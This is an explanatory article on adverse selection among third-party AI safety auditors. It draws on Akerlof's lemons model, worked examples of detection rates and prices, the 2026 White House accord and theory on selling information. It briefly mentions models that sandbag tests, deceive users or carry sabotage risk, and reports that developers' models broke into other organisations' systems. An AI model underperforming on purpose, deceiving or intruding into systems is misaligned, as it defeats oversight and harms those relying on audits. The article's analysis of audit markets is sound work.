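# Adverse selection in markets for third-party AI safety assurance and audits

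## What AI safety assurance is, who sells it and who pays

AI safety assurance is any statement by an outside party, based on an audit, evaluation or certification, about whether an AI system or its developer meets safety claims or standards. The developer is the company whose system or practices the auditor examines, and the auditor can be a firm, a nonprofit or a government institute. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), rigorous auditing of the companies with the most capable AI did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though a number of groups were doing parts of the job. A year later, six large American technology companies had told the White House that each would hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026.

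Auditors differ in their ability to find real dangers. Given a model and a month, one team may discover that the model will help a patient amateur break into a power company's network. Another may spend the same month running its usual tests and report no problems. People who act on these reports often can't tell which kind of team wrote them. The better team may stay in the market if good work earns it a reputation. But people with a rare gift for finding flaws may have more rewarding things to do than sell reports at the going price, and may leave the business to less capable auditors.

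### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

Policy discussion tends not to distinguish between these words. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), "third-party assessment" covers outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between the terms more sharply. Suppose, for example, that a developer states that a filter stops its chatbot from explaining how to culture a dangerous virus.

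Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An auditor would check that the filter exists and runs on the version customers use. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. An evaluator would try to get a few thousand cleverly worded requests past the filter and count how many succeed. An audit is broader than either. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor would probably both verify and evaluate the filter, and also ask who may switch it off and what happens inside the company when it fails. In certification, the certifier attests that a product or organisation meets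 a published standard.

These jobs require different abilities. Confirming that a filter is running takes access and diligence, while finding an odd phrasing that defeats it takes someone good at attacking AI systems. Brundage and colleagues note that the results of such attacks, known as red-teaming, depend on the skill of the people doing them. A buyer who orders "an audit" may get mostly routine checks or mostly red-teaming.

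The standard also matters, because an auditor who checks compliance examines only what the standard covers. Brundage and colleagues compared how company safety policies, state laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. All the texts fully cover information security. The European code also fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, which the company policies and state laws cover in part. None fully covers social harms, and the state laws omit them.

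### How deep an audit goes

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, by how much confidence a reader may place in the conclusion.

An AAL-1 audit covers one system and takes a few weeks, or at most a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model through the developer's programming interface, reads the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and can switch off the filters that normally block some inputs and outputs. The auditor takes the company's word for much of the rest, such as how it trained the model. An AAL-2 audit takes months and also covers company practice. The auditor interviews staff, reads internal logs and repeats a sample of the developer's own tests. The auditor also checks for sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could.

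AAL-3 is a multiyear engagement in which auditors have full access to the internals of every model and the authority to examine any area of concern. AAL-4 adds continuous checking designed to catch a developer that is actively trying to deceive. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can find honest mistakes but are much less likely to expose fraud.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. They counted the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become workable in the first half of 2026 and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people arguing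 for more auditing would also supply it.

The levels describe how long the auditor stays, what the auditor may see and which methods the auditor uses, but they do not measure how good the auditor is. Two teams could both meet every condition of AAL-1 and differ greatly in what they find. This limits how useful the levels are for working out who ends up selling assurance.

An auditor can also be right about one system and still learn little about the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the whole company by one system, and they describe several ways of making this mistake. An auditor may pass the public flagship without examining a riskier internal model that has wider permissions. The developer may relax a filter or connect a new tool a week after the tests, so that the report no longer describes the current product. Components that are safe alone may be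 unsafe when engineers combine them into an agent that works for hours. And even if the public interface is well guarded, a thief may be able to copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without any safeguards.

### Who the auditors are

Three kinds of auditor stand out in late 2026, and they differ in who pays them, who picks them and what they get to see.

| Kind of auditor | Examples | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Usual access |
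|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce | Donors, sometimes developers | The developer, if the work needs non-public access | Mostly what the public gets; internal material in a few cases |
| Compliance firms | Schellman | The client, often the developer | The client | Whatever the agreed scope includes |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | The government, with the developer's cooperation | Models before release; in a few cases internal documents |

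The specialist evaluators are research groups with roots in the nonprofit world. METR measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their users, and Transluce builds tools for inspecting what models do. Because their staff study the dangers of AI directly, these groups are a natural place to look for people who can detect them. Their bargaining position is weak, however, because although anyone can test a public chatbot, they need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model or the records of how it was made. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access that an ordinary user has. Those with more access worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and the developer had a large say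 in the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Compliance firms come from the older business of checking companies' financial, security and privacy controls. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells AI assurance under accreditation, meaning that a higher body has formally found it competent and independent enough for the work. Usually, the client hires the firm, the two agree on a scope, and the firm tests what falls inside it. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, warns in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator may accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers read as an endorsement of the whole system, or may review controls it helped to design. Desai also concedes that assurance professionals know governance and evidence, while technical evaluators know model behaviour and attacks, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

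Some sellers are trying to combine the two. The American accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) have announced a joint product that pairs SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's security controls, with a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1. The product includes technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter. Repeating the tests partly addresses the concern that reports go out of date, but it doesn't establish how much the tests catch.

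Government institutes don't risk losing a fee when they report bad news. The British and American institutes have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In a few projects, they have also examined internal documentation and the models' written reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on government review of frontier models, the most capable ones. The order set a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, after pushback from the industry, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the major AI companies met officials again in August and came away with a voluntary framework.

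Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private auditors to do most of the auditing, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the technology, and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. If governments struggle to hire and keep specialists on public salaries, private auditors may well struggle too, because they compete with the AI companies for the same few people.

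Developers have also occasionally assessed one another's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. There is little doubt that the two companies have the skill to do this, but their independence is less certain because they are competitors.

### Where the demand comes from

Much of the new demand for assurance in the United States comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. The president has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Before the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump,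 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control that the signers committed to. Each company sets up internal controls over its models, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor checks this independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems reported. The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

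Under the third layer of the September text, as printed in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is mainly verification. An auditor can truthfully report that every control operates as intended even if the people who designed the controls never considered the danger that matters. The White House described a broader job in December, when the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A compliance firm that verifies controls well could be unsuited to monitoring model safety.

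Desai points out that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Schellman stands to gain from any rule that favours accredited firms, but the gap Desai identifies is real.

On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each developer's deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before its deadline for having the standards against which the auditor would judge it. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the pledges remain voluntary.

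Lawmakers are another source of demand. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, which would make the demand recurring, and lawmakers in California and Virginia have taken up rules for auditors. At the federal level, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower frontier development. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. Evaluators inside a lab could see much more than those with access only to a test version, but their competence and who gets to send them would matter as much as they do now.

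Customers such as banks and hospitals can seldom examine a frontier model properly themselves, and Brundage and colleagues expect shared outside assessments to save each buyer from having to try. They also expect a good audit to help developers win contracts, especially with governments and regulated industries, and insurers may come to want audits before they offer cover.

All these people are relying parties, meaning they act on a report they did not make. A hospital that licenses a chatbot because an auditor passed it is a relying party, and so is a regulator who takes no action against the developer for the same reason. In most of the arrangements above, the relying party neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

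### Why the quality of the work is hard to see

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. A driver who pays for new brake parts, for example, may never learn whether the old ones would have lasted another year. AI safety assurance is a rather severe case because the harms people most want to avoid are rare, so a bad audit can go unpunished for years. Experts have trouble assessing safety too. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement about the key risks. Published details are often too sparse for an outsider to check the work, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes do not even name the evaluators they used.

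A relying party could judge most of what matters about an auditor's skill from two numbers, the detection rate and the rate of false alarms. The detection rate is the probability that the auditor finds a serious flaw that is present. An auditor who examines 20 systems, each with one such flaw, and finds 12 of the flaws has a detection rate of 60%. A false alarm is a report of a serious flaw that does not exist. For example, an auditor might warn that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, and a chemist might then show that the recipe would produce nothing. Both numbers are necessary because an auditor who condemned every system would have a perfect detection rate but would not help anyone distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

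Relying parties mostly see the report, not either number. They usually hope for a clean report, one that names no serious flaw, such as a letter stating that three weeks of testing found no dangerous behaviour. An auditor can issue the same letter whether the system is sound or the auditor missed a flaw.

The reliability of a clean report depends heavily on the auditor's detection rate, as some hypothetical figures show. Suppose that 20 in every 100 systems have a serious flaw, and that two auditors never raise false alarms but have detection rates of 90% and 30%. The stronger auditor misses 2 of the 20 flawed systems and issues 82 clean reports, of which about 2% are wrong. The weaker auditor misses 14 and issues 94 clean reports, of which about 15% are wrong. A clean report from the weaker auditor is therefore about six times as likely to cover a dangerous system. Yet the only visible difference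 is that one auditor issues 82 clean reports and the other 94. If each had only a handful of clients, that difference could not be distinguished from luck or from one auditor having more careful clients.

Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing partly because customers cannot tell which AI developers are careful. Careful developers bear higher costs than rivals who make similar claims without taking the same care. Auditors can correct this only to the extent that customers can tell which auditors are careful.

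## How adverse selection among auditors works

When buyers cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, they pay both the same price, which may be too low for the careful ones to stay in business. The classic account is Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which explains why a new car loses a lot of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. An owner soon learns whether the car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad used cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars can't get what their cars are worth and tend to keep them, so most of the cars for sale are lemons.

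In the paper's formal model, the market disappears. One group of people owns all the cars, whose quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to anyone in a second group, so selling any car to the second group could benefit both sides. But buyers cannot see *x*. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. To a buyer, the average car on offer is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is always less than the price, so nobody trades. At a price of 1, for example, buyers expect a car worth 0.75 to them. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw and buyers expect a car worth only 0.56.

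Nobody in this model lies. The harm comes from owners knowing more than buyers, which lets them hold back the good cars. If owners also knew only the average quality, they would value any car at 1, buyers would value it at 1.5, and the cars could sell at a price in between. Akerlof also explained that no single seller can fix this, because a seller who brings a good car to market raises the average quality, which mainly benefits the other sellers.

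The argument applies to auditors if four premises hold: auditors differ in ability; buyers cannot see the difference; able auditors cost more to keep in the business, either because their work is more expensive or because they could do something more rewarding instead; and buyers want audits to find flaws.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical market, one AI system in ten has a serious flaw that will cost a relying party, such as an insurer or a hospital chain, $20m unless someone finds it first. Each relying party buys an audit for its own use and avoids the whole loss if the auditor finds the flaw. When a flaw is present, a strong auditor finds it 80% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. Neither raises false alarms.

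A strong audit is worth $1.6m to the relying party (0.1 × 0.8 × $20m), and a weak one is worth $0.2m (0.1 × 0.1 × $20m).

| Invented example | Strong auditor | Weak auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 10% |
| Value of an audit to the relying party | $1.6m | $0.2m |
| Cost of supplying it | $1.0m | $0.1m |
| Value minus cost | $0.6m | $0.1m |
| Share of reports that are clean | 92% | 99% |
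| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | about 2% | about 9% |

Both kinds of audit are worth more than they cost, so both would sell if buyers could tell them apart. Suppose buyers know only that half the auditors are strong. An audit from an unknown auditor is then worth $0.9m, the average of $1.6m for a strong audit and $0.2m for a weak one, and no sensible buyer will pay more. A strong auditor would lose at least $0.1m on every job, so the strong auditors leave. Each departure lowers the average. An audit is worth $0.48m once only one auditor in five is strong, and $0.2m once only weak auditors remain, which is still enough to cover their costs.

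So this market survives, unlike Akerlof's. But if there were originally ten auditors doing one audit each, the total gain from their work has fallen from $3.5m to $0.5m. An outsider might still think the market healthy, since audits are cheap and almost every report is clean.

The strong auditors stay only if they make up enough of the market. If *s* is their share, buyers will pay up to 1.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) million dollars, which covers a strong auditor's cost of $1.0m only if *s* is at least 4/7, or about 57%. Even above that share, new weak auditors can drive them out. With twelve strong auditors and eight weak ones, the price can be as high as $1.04m. At that price a strong auditor makes $0.04m per audit and a weak one makes $0.94m, which is a strong incentive to set up as a weak auditor. A ninth weak auditor brings the strong share down to exactly 4/7, and a tenth brings the price below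 $1.0m, so the strong auditors leave. Charging more wouldn't help them, because weak auditors can ask for the same price and would keep more of it.

As in the earlier comparison of two auditors, the reports do little to help buyers tell strong auditors from weak ones. A clean report from a strong auditor lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2% (2 of 92 clean reports are wrong), while one from a weak auditor lowers it only to about 9% (9 of 99). A hospital with a single clean report can't tell which kind of auditor wrote it.

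A buyer can learn a bit more from several reports than from one. A weak auditor would produce ten clean reports in a row about 90% of the time and a strong one about 43% of the time, so a spotless record is mild evidence of weakness. A buyer who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the auditor is strong at about one in three. A single genuine find is much better evidence of strength, because a strong auditor is eight times as likely to produce one. It would raise the same buyer's estimate from 50% to 89%. But even a strong auditor makes a find in only 8 audits out of 100, and the developer may have a contractual right to keep it secret.

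### Three problems that look similar

Weak audits at low prices can have other causes, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

**Moral hazard** is the problem of a seller who could do good work but shirks or skews the result because nobody can see. Suppose a strong auditor in the example accepts $0.9m but runs only the weak auditor's $0.1m of tests. It makes $0.8m, whereas it would have lost $0.1m by doing the job properly. So if effort is hidden, able auditors may stay in the market but stop trying. Buyers who expect this will again pay only $0.2m. Prices and reports look the same as when able auditors have left, but here they are still available, and checking their work could get them to do it well. Checking helps much less with an auditor who lacks ability, because the records may show a month of honest effort.

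In the model in *Audit the Auditors* (2026), the auditor privately chooses how hard to work. Less effort makes a clean report more likely, but also makes someone more likely to detect the deficiency. An auditor works harder when the relying party has some information of its own to compare with the report, but few relying parties in AI have much. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), when a company selects and pays its own auditor, the auditor's hope for repeat business puts its independence at risk. This can happen to a very able auditor as easily as to a mediocre one.

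*Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* presents a model in which more skilled auditors do better audits, whether or not others can see their skill. When standards rise, some auditors with little skill respond by doing worse work, and average quality can fall. A rule meant to make auditors try harder may therefore lower audit quality if the problem is that some of them lack skill.

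Brundage and colleagues use "adverse selection" to describe a problem among developers, in which careless AI companies undercut careful ones. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) examined the same problem from the customer's side, in a user study that simulated a market of good and bad AI systems at a uniform price. Participants received different amounts of information about each system's quality, and those who received none had to learn from experience over repeated trials. Experience is a reasonable way to find out whether a system gives accurate answers, but a poor way to find out whether an auditor can detect a flaw that occurs in one system out of ten and may not cause harm for years.

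A clean report from a weak auditor does little to distinguish a careful developer with a sound system from a careless rival. In the example, a developer with a flawed system has a 20% chance of getting a clean report from a strong auditor and a 90% chance of getting one from a weak auditor.

**Demand for a certificate alone** favors the weak auditor even when every auditor's detection rate is public. Suppose a developer needs a certificate to win a contract, and the customer will accept one from any auditor. The weak auditor can charge anything above $0.1m, while the strong one can't go below $1.0m, so the weak auditor gets the work. A developer that dislikes bad news also has reason to prefer the weak auditor, who reports a flaw in 1 of every 100 audits, compared with 8 for the strong one.

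Akerlof compared lemons with Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good, but called the analogy incomplete. With money, both parties can presumably tell good coins from bad, and the bad ones circulate because they buy just as much. Certificates that all satisfy the same requirement resemble Gresham's coins more closely than used cars do. The six American companies' pledge to hire an external auditor is open to this problem because any auditor appears to satisfy it.

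*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a similar case, in which governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. A good regulator invests in tools and staff, while a bad one saves the money and detects nothing. Companies see which kind they have before they decide how careful to be. Their fees don't cover the extra cost of good oversight, so good regulators lose money, and without government intervention every regulator chooses to be bad. A flat government payment for each company overseen doesn't change this if the government can't tell the two kinds apart, because bad regulators collect the same payment and still have lower costs.

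The model also includes a benefit that the worked example leaves out. Some companies take care only when they see that their regulator is good. A strong auditor may therefore prevent flaws as well as find them. If so, strong audits are worth more to the public than the $1.6m a single relying party would pay.

### How well the premises hold

#### Auditors differ in ability

How much auditors' performance differs depends on the task. Buyers lose little if the most talented auditors stop doing routine verification, but the loss should be greater when the flaws are hard to find.

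*Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting* examined the partners who lead audits at the American arms of the Big Four accounting firms. Companies were less likely to have to restate their accounts later if the partner specialised in their industry, but the study found this advantage only in difficult audits. If AI auditing is similar, adverse selection would do most of its damage in searches for unfamiliar dangers and little in routine verification.

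#### Buyers cannot see the difference

The same study is evidence against the premise that buyers see no differences between auditors and pay them all the same. Specialist partners earned higher fees, so clients could evidently recognise specialists and were willing to pay more for them. But clients also paid extra for simple audits, where specialists had no better record on restatements. The premium on simple audits was smaller where the client knew more relative to the auditor. Buyers seem able to recognise a credential but not to judge when it is worth the higher fee.

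*The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) describes a mature market that is harder for the theory to explain. Members of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's financial audit, were given a series of choices between auditors with different strengths. They put accuracy ahead of experience, inspection record and quality controls. Judging by how rarely American public companies now make material restatements, audit quality appears to be at a historic high, and the committees seem to "get what they want", even though the audited companies pay the auditors.

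Two differences make it risky to expect the same of AI. Audit committees can judge auditors by restatements, but nobody publishes a comparable count of the AI flaws that auditors missed. Even restatements are an imperfect measure, because they count only the errors that someone eventually found. Financial auditing has also had generations to develop its standards and inspections. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described the quality of British AI assurance services as "currently unclear". Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but it was difficult to tell how good they were, and none came from a body that the national accreditation service had approved. The British market then had over 524 companies, and buyers had no reliable guide for choosing among them.

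Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) point out that in markets for credence goods, the expert can typically observe what the customer needs. For example, a mechanic can see whether the brakes are worn. But an AI auditor who finds no problems often doesn't know whether they missed any, so they may know little more than the buyer about whether problems exist.

#### Able auditors cost more

If strong auditors had no higher costs than weak ones, they would accept the average price and no auditor would leave. In the example, the minimum share of strong auditors needed to keep them in the market is (their cost − $0.2m) / $1.4m. That share is about 21% if their cost is $0.5m and about 79% if it is $1.3m.

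Better auditing may not be more expensive. Brundage and colleagues expect higher assurance levels to cost more and take longer, but a report can state its level, and buyers can pay accordingly. Adverse selection concerns differences in skill between auditors working at the same level. A skilled attacker might find in two days what a less skilled team would miss in a month, so the better audit would take fewer hours.

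The higher cost may instead be the other work the gifted attacker gives up for those two days. *Endogenous Entry in Markets with Unobserved Quality* (Creane and Jeitschko, 2012) shows that, for most purposes, the theory is the same whether high quality costs more to produce or the high-quality seller has a better alternative. Its examples include lawyers, accountants and doctors who can join a firm or hospital instead of practising alone. The evidence that able AI auditors have better alternatives is indirect but plausible. The UK government reported that assurance firms, particularly small ones, were struggling to attract and keep staff with the right skills.

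Nonprofit auditors may be able to charge less, because donors may cover some of their costs and their staff may accept lower pay for work they believe in. In the example where half the auditors are strong, a grant of $0.1m per audit would be just enough to keep the strong ones in the market. But if donors can't tell strong auditors from weak ones either, the weak ones will apply for the grants too.

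#### Auditors may not know their own ability

Car owners in Akerlof's model know the quality of their cars, but an auditor may have only a vague idea of its own detection rate. The weak auditor in the example misses 9 flaws in 100 audits and will learn of them only if they cause harm that someone traces back to a system it passed, so its staff may sincerely believe they are excellent. The market can therefore fill with weak auditors without any dishonesty, and asking auditors how good they are won't help much.

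Auditors' ignorance of their own quality can prevent adverse selection while it lasts. Akerlof showed that trade recovers when buyers and sellers have the same estimate of each item's quality. Suppose that no auditor in the example knows its own type and each expects an audit to cost $0.55m, the average of $1.0m and $0.1m. The $0.9m that buyers will pay then covers every auditor's expected cost, so strong auditors stay in the market along with weak ones. But this ignorance is easily lost. An AI company that tries to recruit an auditor's staff will test them, and the best of them will learn from its offers what they are worth.

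Later theory makes the effect of partial ignorance hard to predict. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, found that giving sellers better information does not always reduce trade. Better information makes buyers more suspicious of whatever is for sale, which lowers demand, but it can also change how much sellers offer. The net effect on trade depends on which effect is larger. Kessler (2001), in *Revisiting the Lemons Market*, assumed that some sellers do not know the quality of what they sell, and found that more ignorance could make the market work better or worse.

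*Information Uncertainty* (Janssen and Roy, 2023) describes a market in which buyers and sellers are unsure whether others are informed. A seller who doesn't know an asset's quality tries to learn it from the bids, and buyers may bid alike to prevent this. Trade can then fail even when everyone is equally ignorant. A party relying on a confident auditor is in a somewhat similar position, because it can't tell whether the auditor's confidence rests on any evidence.

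Levin's firmer result is that giving buyers better information always improves trade, provided that demand falls as the price rises. For AI assurance, this suggests that measuring auditors and publishing the results is safer than telling each auditor its score in private, because an auditor that privately learns it is strong may leave the market.

#### The threat can be real before anyone leaves

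It is odd that able auditors enter the business if they can foresee all this. Creane and Jeitschko studied why sellers enter such markets when, like many new audit firms, they discover their own quality only after they have invested. In their example, ten sellers each offer one unit. Half turn out to be high quality, with a supply cost of 2.20, and half low quality, with a supply cost of 1.50. The price is 2.25, so both kinds make money, with an average profit of 0.40. An eleventh seller would push the price down to about 2.03, below the cost of high quality. The high-quality sellers would then leave one after another, demand would fall with the average quality, and the price would end up at no more than 1.50. A potential eleventh seller who foresees this stays out, even if entry costs very little.

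The market therefore keeps its good sellers, with fewer competitors and higher profits than an economist would otherwise expect. A shortage of new AI audit firms, or unusually high fees at existing ones, could be a sign of adverse selection that hasn't happened yet. Either could also result from the shortage of skilled staff, and fees alone would not be enough to identify the cause.

Policies that encourage many new auditors to enter the market quickly could cause the collapse that the small number of sellers had been preventing. An unexpected fall in demand could also cause it. In Creane and Jeitschko's model, prices crash after such a fall and quality deteriorates at the same time. Much of the new American demand for AI audits comes from voluntary pledges, which companies can drop.

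## Why someone who can find risks would sell the findings

People who sell stock tips are often asked why they don't simply buy the stock. Trading on a good tip ought to earn more than a subscription fee, so the offer to sell can look like evidence that the tip is poor. The question matters for AI auditors because able ones will leave a market that underpays them only if they have something better to do. Economists call an able auditor's best alternative to selling assurance their outside option.

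### Why information is hard to sell

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) described a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. Buyers can't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay. Suppose a red team tells a developer that it has found a phrase that gets past the company's virus filter, and asks for $200,000. The developer can't judge the phrase without seeing it, but if the team sends it, the developer can block it without paying.

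Arrow suggested that a buyer in this position may rely on the average value of similar information in the past. That amounts to paying every seller the same price, which drives the strong auditors out in the worked example.

Even a seller with willing customers has trouble keeping control of information. Any customer can copy it at almost no cost, and employees take what they know to their next job. The seller can keep a secure monopoly only by using the information instead of selling it, but the person who discovers something may not be able to exploit it as well as others could. Arrow also argued that, once information exists, society gains most by giving it to everyone free, but then nobody earns anything by looking for it.

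Auditors avoid part of the paradox by charging before they look. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021), in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*, distinguish between selling an experiment, where the buyer pays in advance for a test whose result is still unknown, and selling a particular result. An audit contract is the sale of an experiment. Its value *V* to the buyer is what they expect to gain by acting after they see the result instead of before:

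*V* = E[max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*)

Here *s* is the test result, *a* is what the buyer does, and *u* is the buyer's payoff. In the worked example, *V* is $1.6m for a strong audit and $0.2m for a weak one, but a buyer must know the auditor's detection rate to work this out. When the auditor charges in advance, the buyer has to judge the auditor instead of valuing an unseen finding.

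### How a seller can prove ability

Anyone can claim to have superior knowledge, which Allen calls the reliability problem in *Contracts to Sell Information*. In Allen's model, investors choose between two assets over a single period, and buyers can't observe how much the seller dislikes risk. A market for information can still exist, and it leaves both sides better off. But the seller can't get the full value of the information, so an intermediary could capture some of the rest.

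People can support their claim to be informed by taking a risk that an uninformed person would avoid. Cabrales and Gottardi (2013), in *Markets for Information*, explain that the advisers in Allen (1990), *The market for information and the origin of financial intermediation*, do this by holding riskier portfolios. An auditor could similarly work for bug bounties, which are rewards that a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report, and would then bear the cost of every search that finds nothing.

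But bounties don't always favour strong auditors. In the worked example, 100 strong audits cost $100m and find 8 flaws, so a strong auditor needs a bounty of $12.5m per flaw to break even. A weak auditor spends $10m on 100 audits and finds one flaw, so it breaks even at $10m. Any bounty that covers the strong auditor's costs is therefore profitable for the weak one too. If a strong audit cost $0.5m, the strong auditor would break even at $6.25m per flaw, and a bounty between that and $10m would attract only strong auditors. Bounties also can't pay for a clean report, which is what most relying parties want.

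A seller can instead reveal the information gradually. In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) study a firm considering whether to hire an agent whose competence is uncertain. The agent can prove her competence, but once she has done so, the firm has no reason to pay for the proof. Her best strategy can be to give some of it away and sell the rest through a series of tests. A competent agent knows she will pass each test and expects to collect every payment, while the amount the firm will pay depends on the chance that she might fail. She still gets only part of the value unless a third party helps, in which case she can get all of it.

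The method requires information that the seller can divide. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, describes the information as "divisible hard evidence". A red team that has found twenty ways around a filter could show the developer one for free and sell the others in batches. A team that has found nothing, or only a single disastrous flaw, can't do this.

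Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, show how profitable a free sample can be when the seller is more worried than the buyer. In their example, a manager deciding whether to update a firewall thinks there is a 90% chance that the firm's data is safe. If the right decision is worth $1m and the wrong one nothing, the manager would pay at most $100,000 for a perfect test, because leaving the firewall alone already seems 90% likely to be right.

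The seller thinks there is a 50% chance that the data is vulnerable, and offers a free first test. The test always gives a warning when the data is vulnerable, and does so in one out of nine cases when it is safe. A warning raises the manager's estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%, and at 50% a perfect test is worth $500,000 to the manager. The seller puts the chance of a warning at 5/9, and expects to earn about $278,000, nearly three times as much as from a single sale. The manager puts that chance at only 20%, and expects to pay $100,000 on average. If the seller's estimate of the danger is closer to the truth, the manager will pay more on average than expected. For this reason, Rivera Mora and Rodriguez find that banning free samples can protect buyers.

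An auditor who thinks AI systems are often dangerous could approach a confident developer in the same way. But the manager and the seller agree on how accurate each test is and disagree only about whether the data is safe. A developer who doubts an auditor's competence has little reason to be alarmed by a free warning from that auditor. Free samples work best for auditors whose findings the developer can easily check, for example by testing whether a phrase gets past the filter.

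### Why informed traders sell

Some theory supports the tipster's critics. Admati and Pfleiderer (1988), in *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets*, showed that some traders should never sell what they know. Cheynel and Levine, in *Analysts’ sale and distribution of non-fundamental information*, state the result this way: a trader who doesn't mind risk, and who alone has information about an asset's real value, will not sell that information to any other trader.

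In the standard model, a trader who alone has some information loses by selling it, because competition reduces the total profit from trading on it. A dealer sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets the price accordingly. When more people trade on the same information, their orders push the price closer to the true value and leave less profit for them to share. If *N* such traders all know the exact value, their joint profit is proportional to √*N*/(*N* + 1). If a lone trader would expect to make $100, two traders would make $94 between them, four would make $80 and ten would make $57. Clients won't pay more for the information than they expect to make from it, so their fees can't make up for the lost profit.

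The reason to sell information changes when someone else already has it. Fishman and Hagerty (1995), in *The Incentive to Sell Financial Market Information*, ask why investment firms hire analysts and then sell the findings instead of trading only for themselves. They argue that selling commits an informed trader to trade aggressively, which makes rivals trade less.

Under the same formula, for example, two informed rivals each expect to make $47. If one of them sells the information to a client for the client's whole expected profit, three people trade on it and make $87 between them. The seller gets $58, which is their own $29 trading profit plus the client's $29, and the rival gets $29. The client doesn't care how much their orders reduce the seller's trading profit, so the two together trade more than the seller would alone. The rival now has reason to find a client too, and if both sell,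 each side gets $40 instead of the $47 they would have made if neither had sold.

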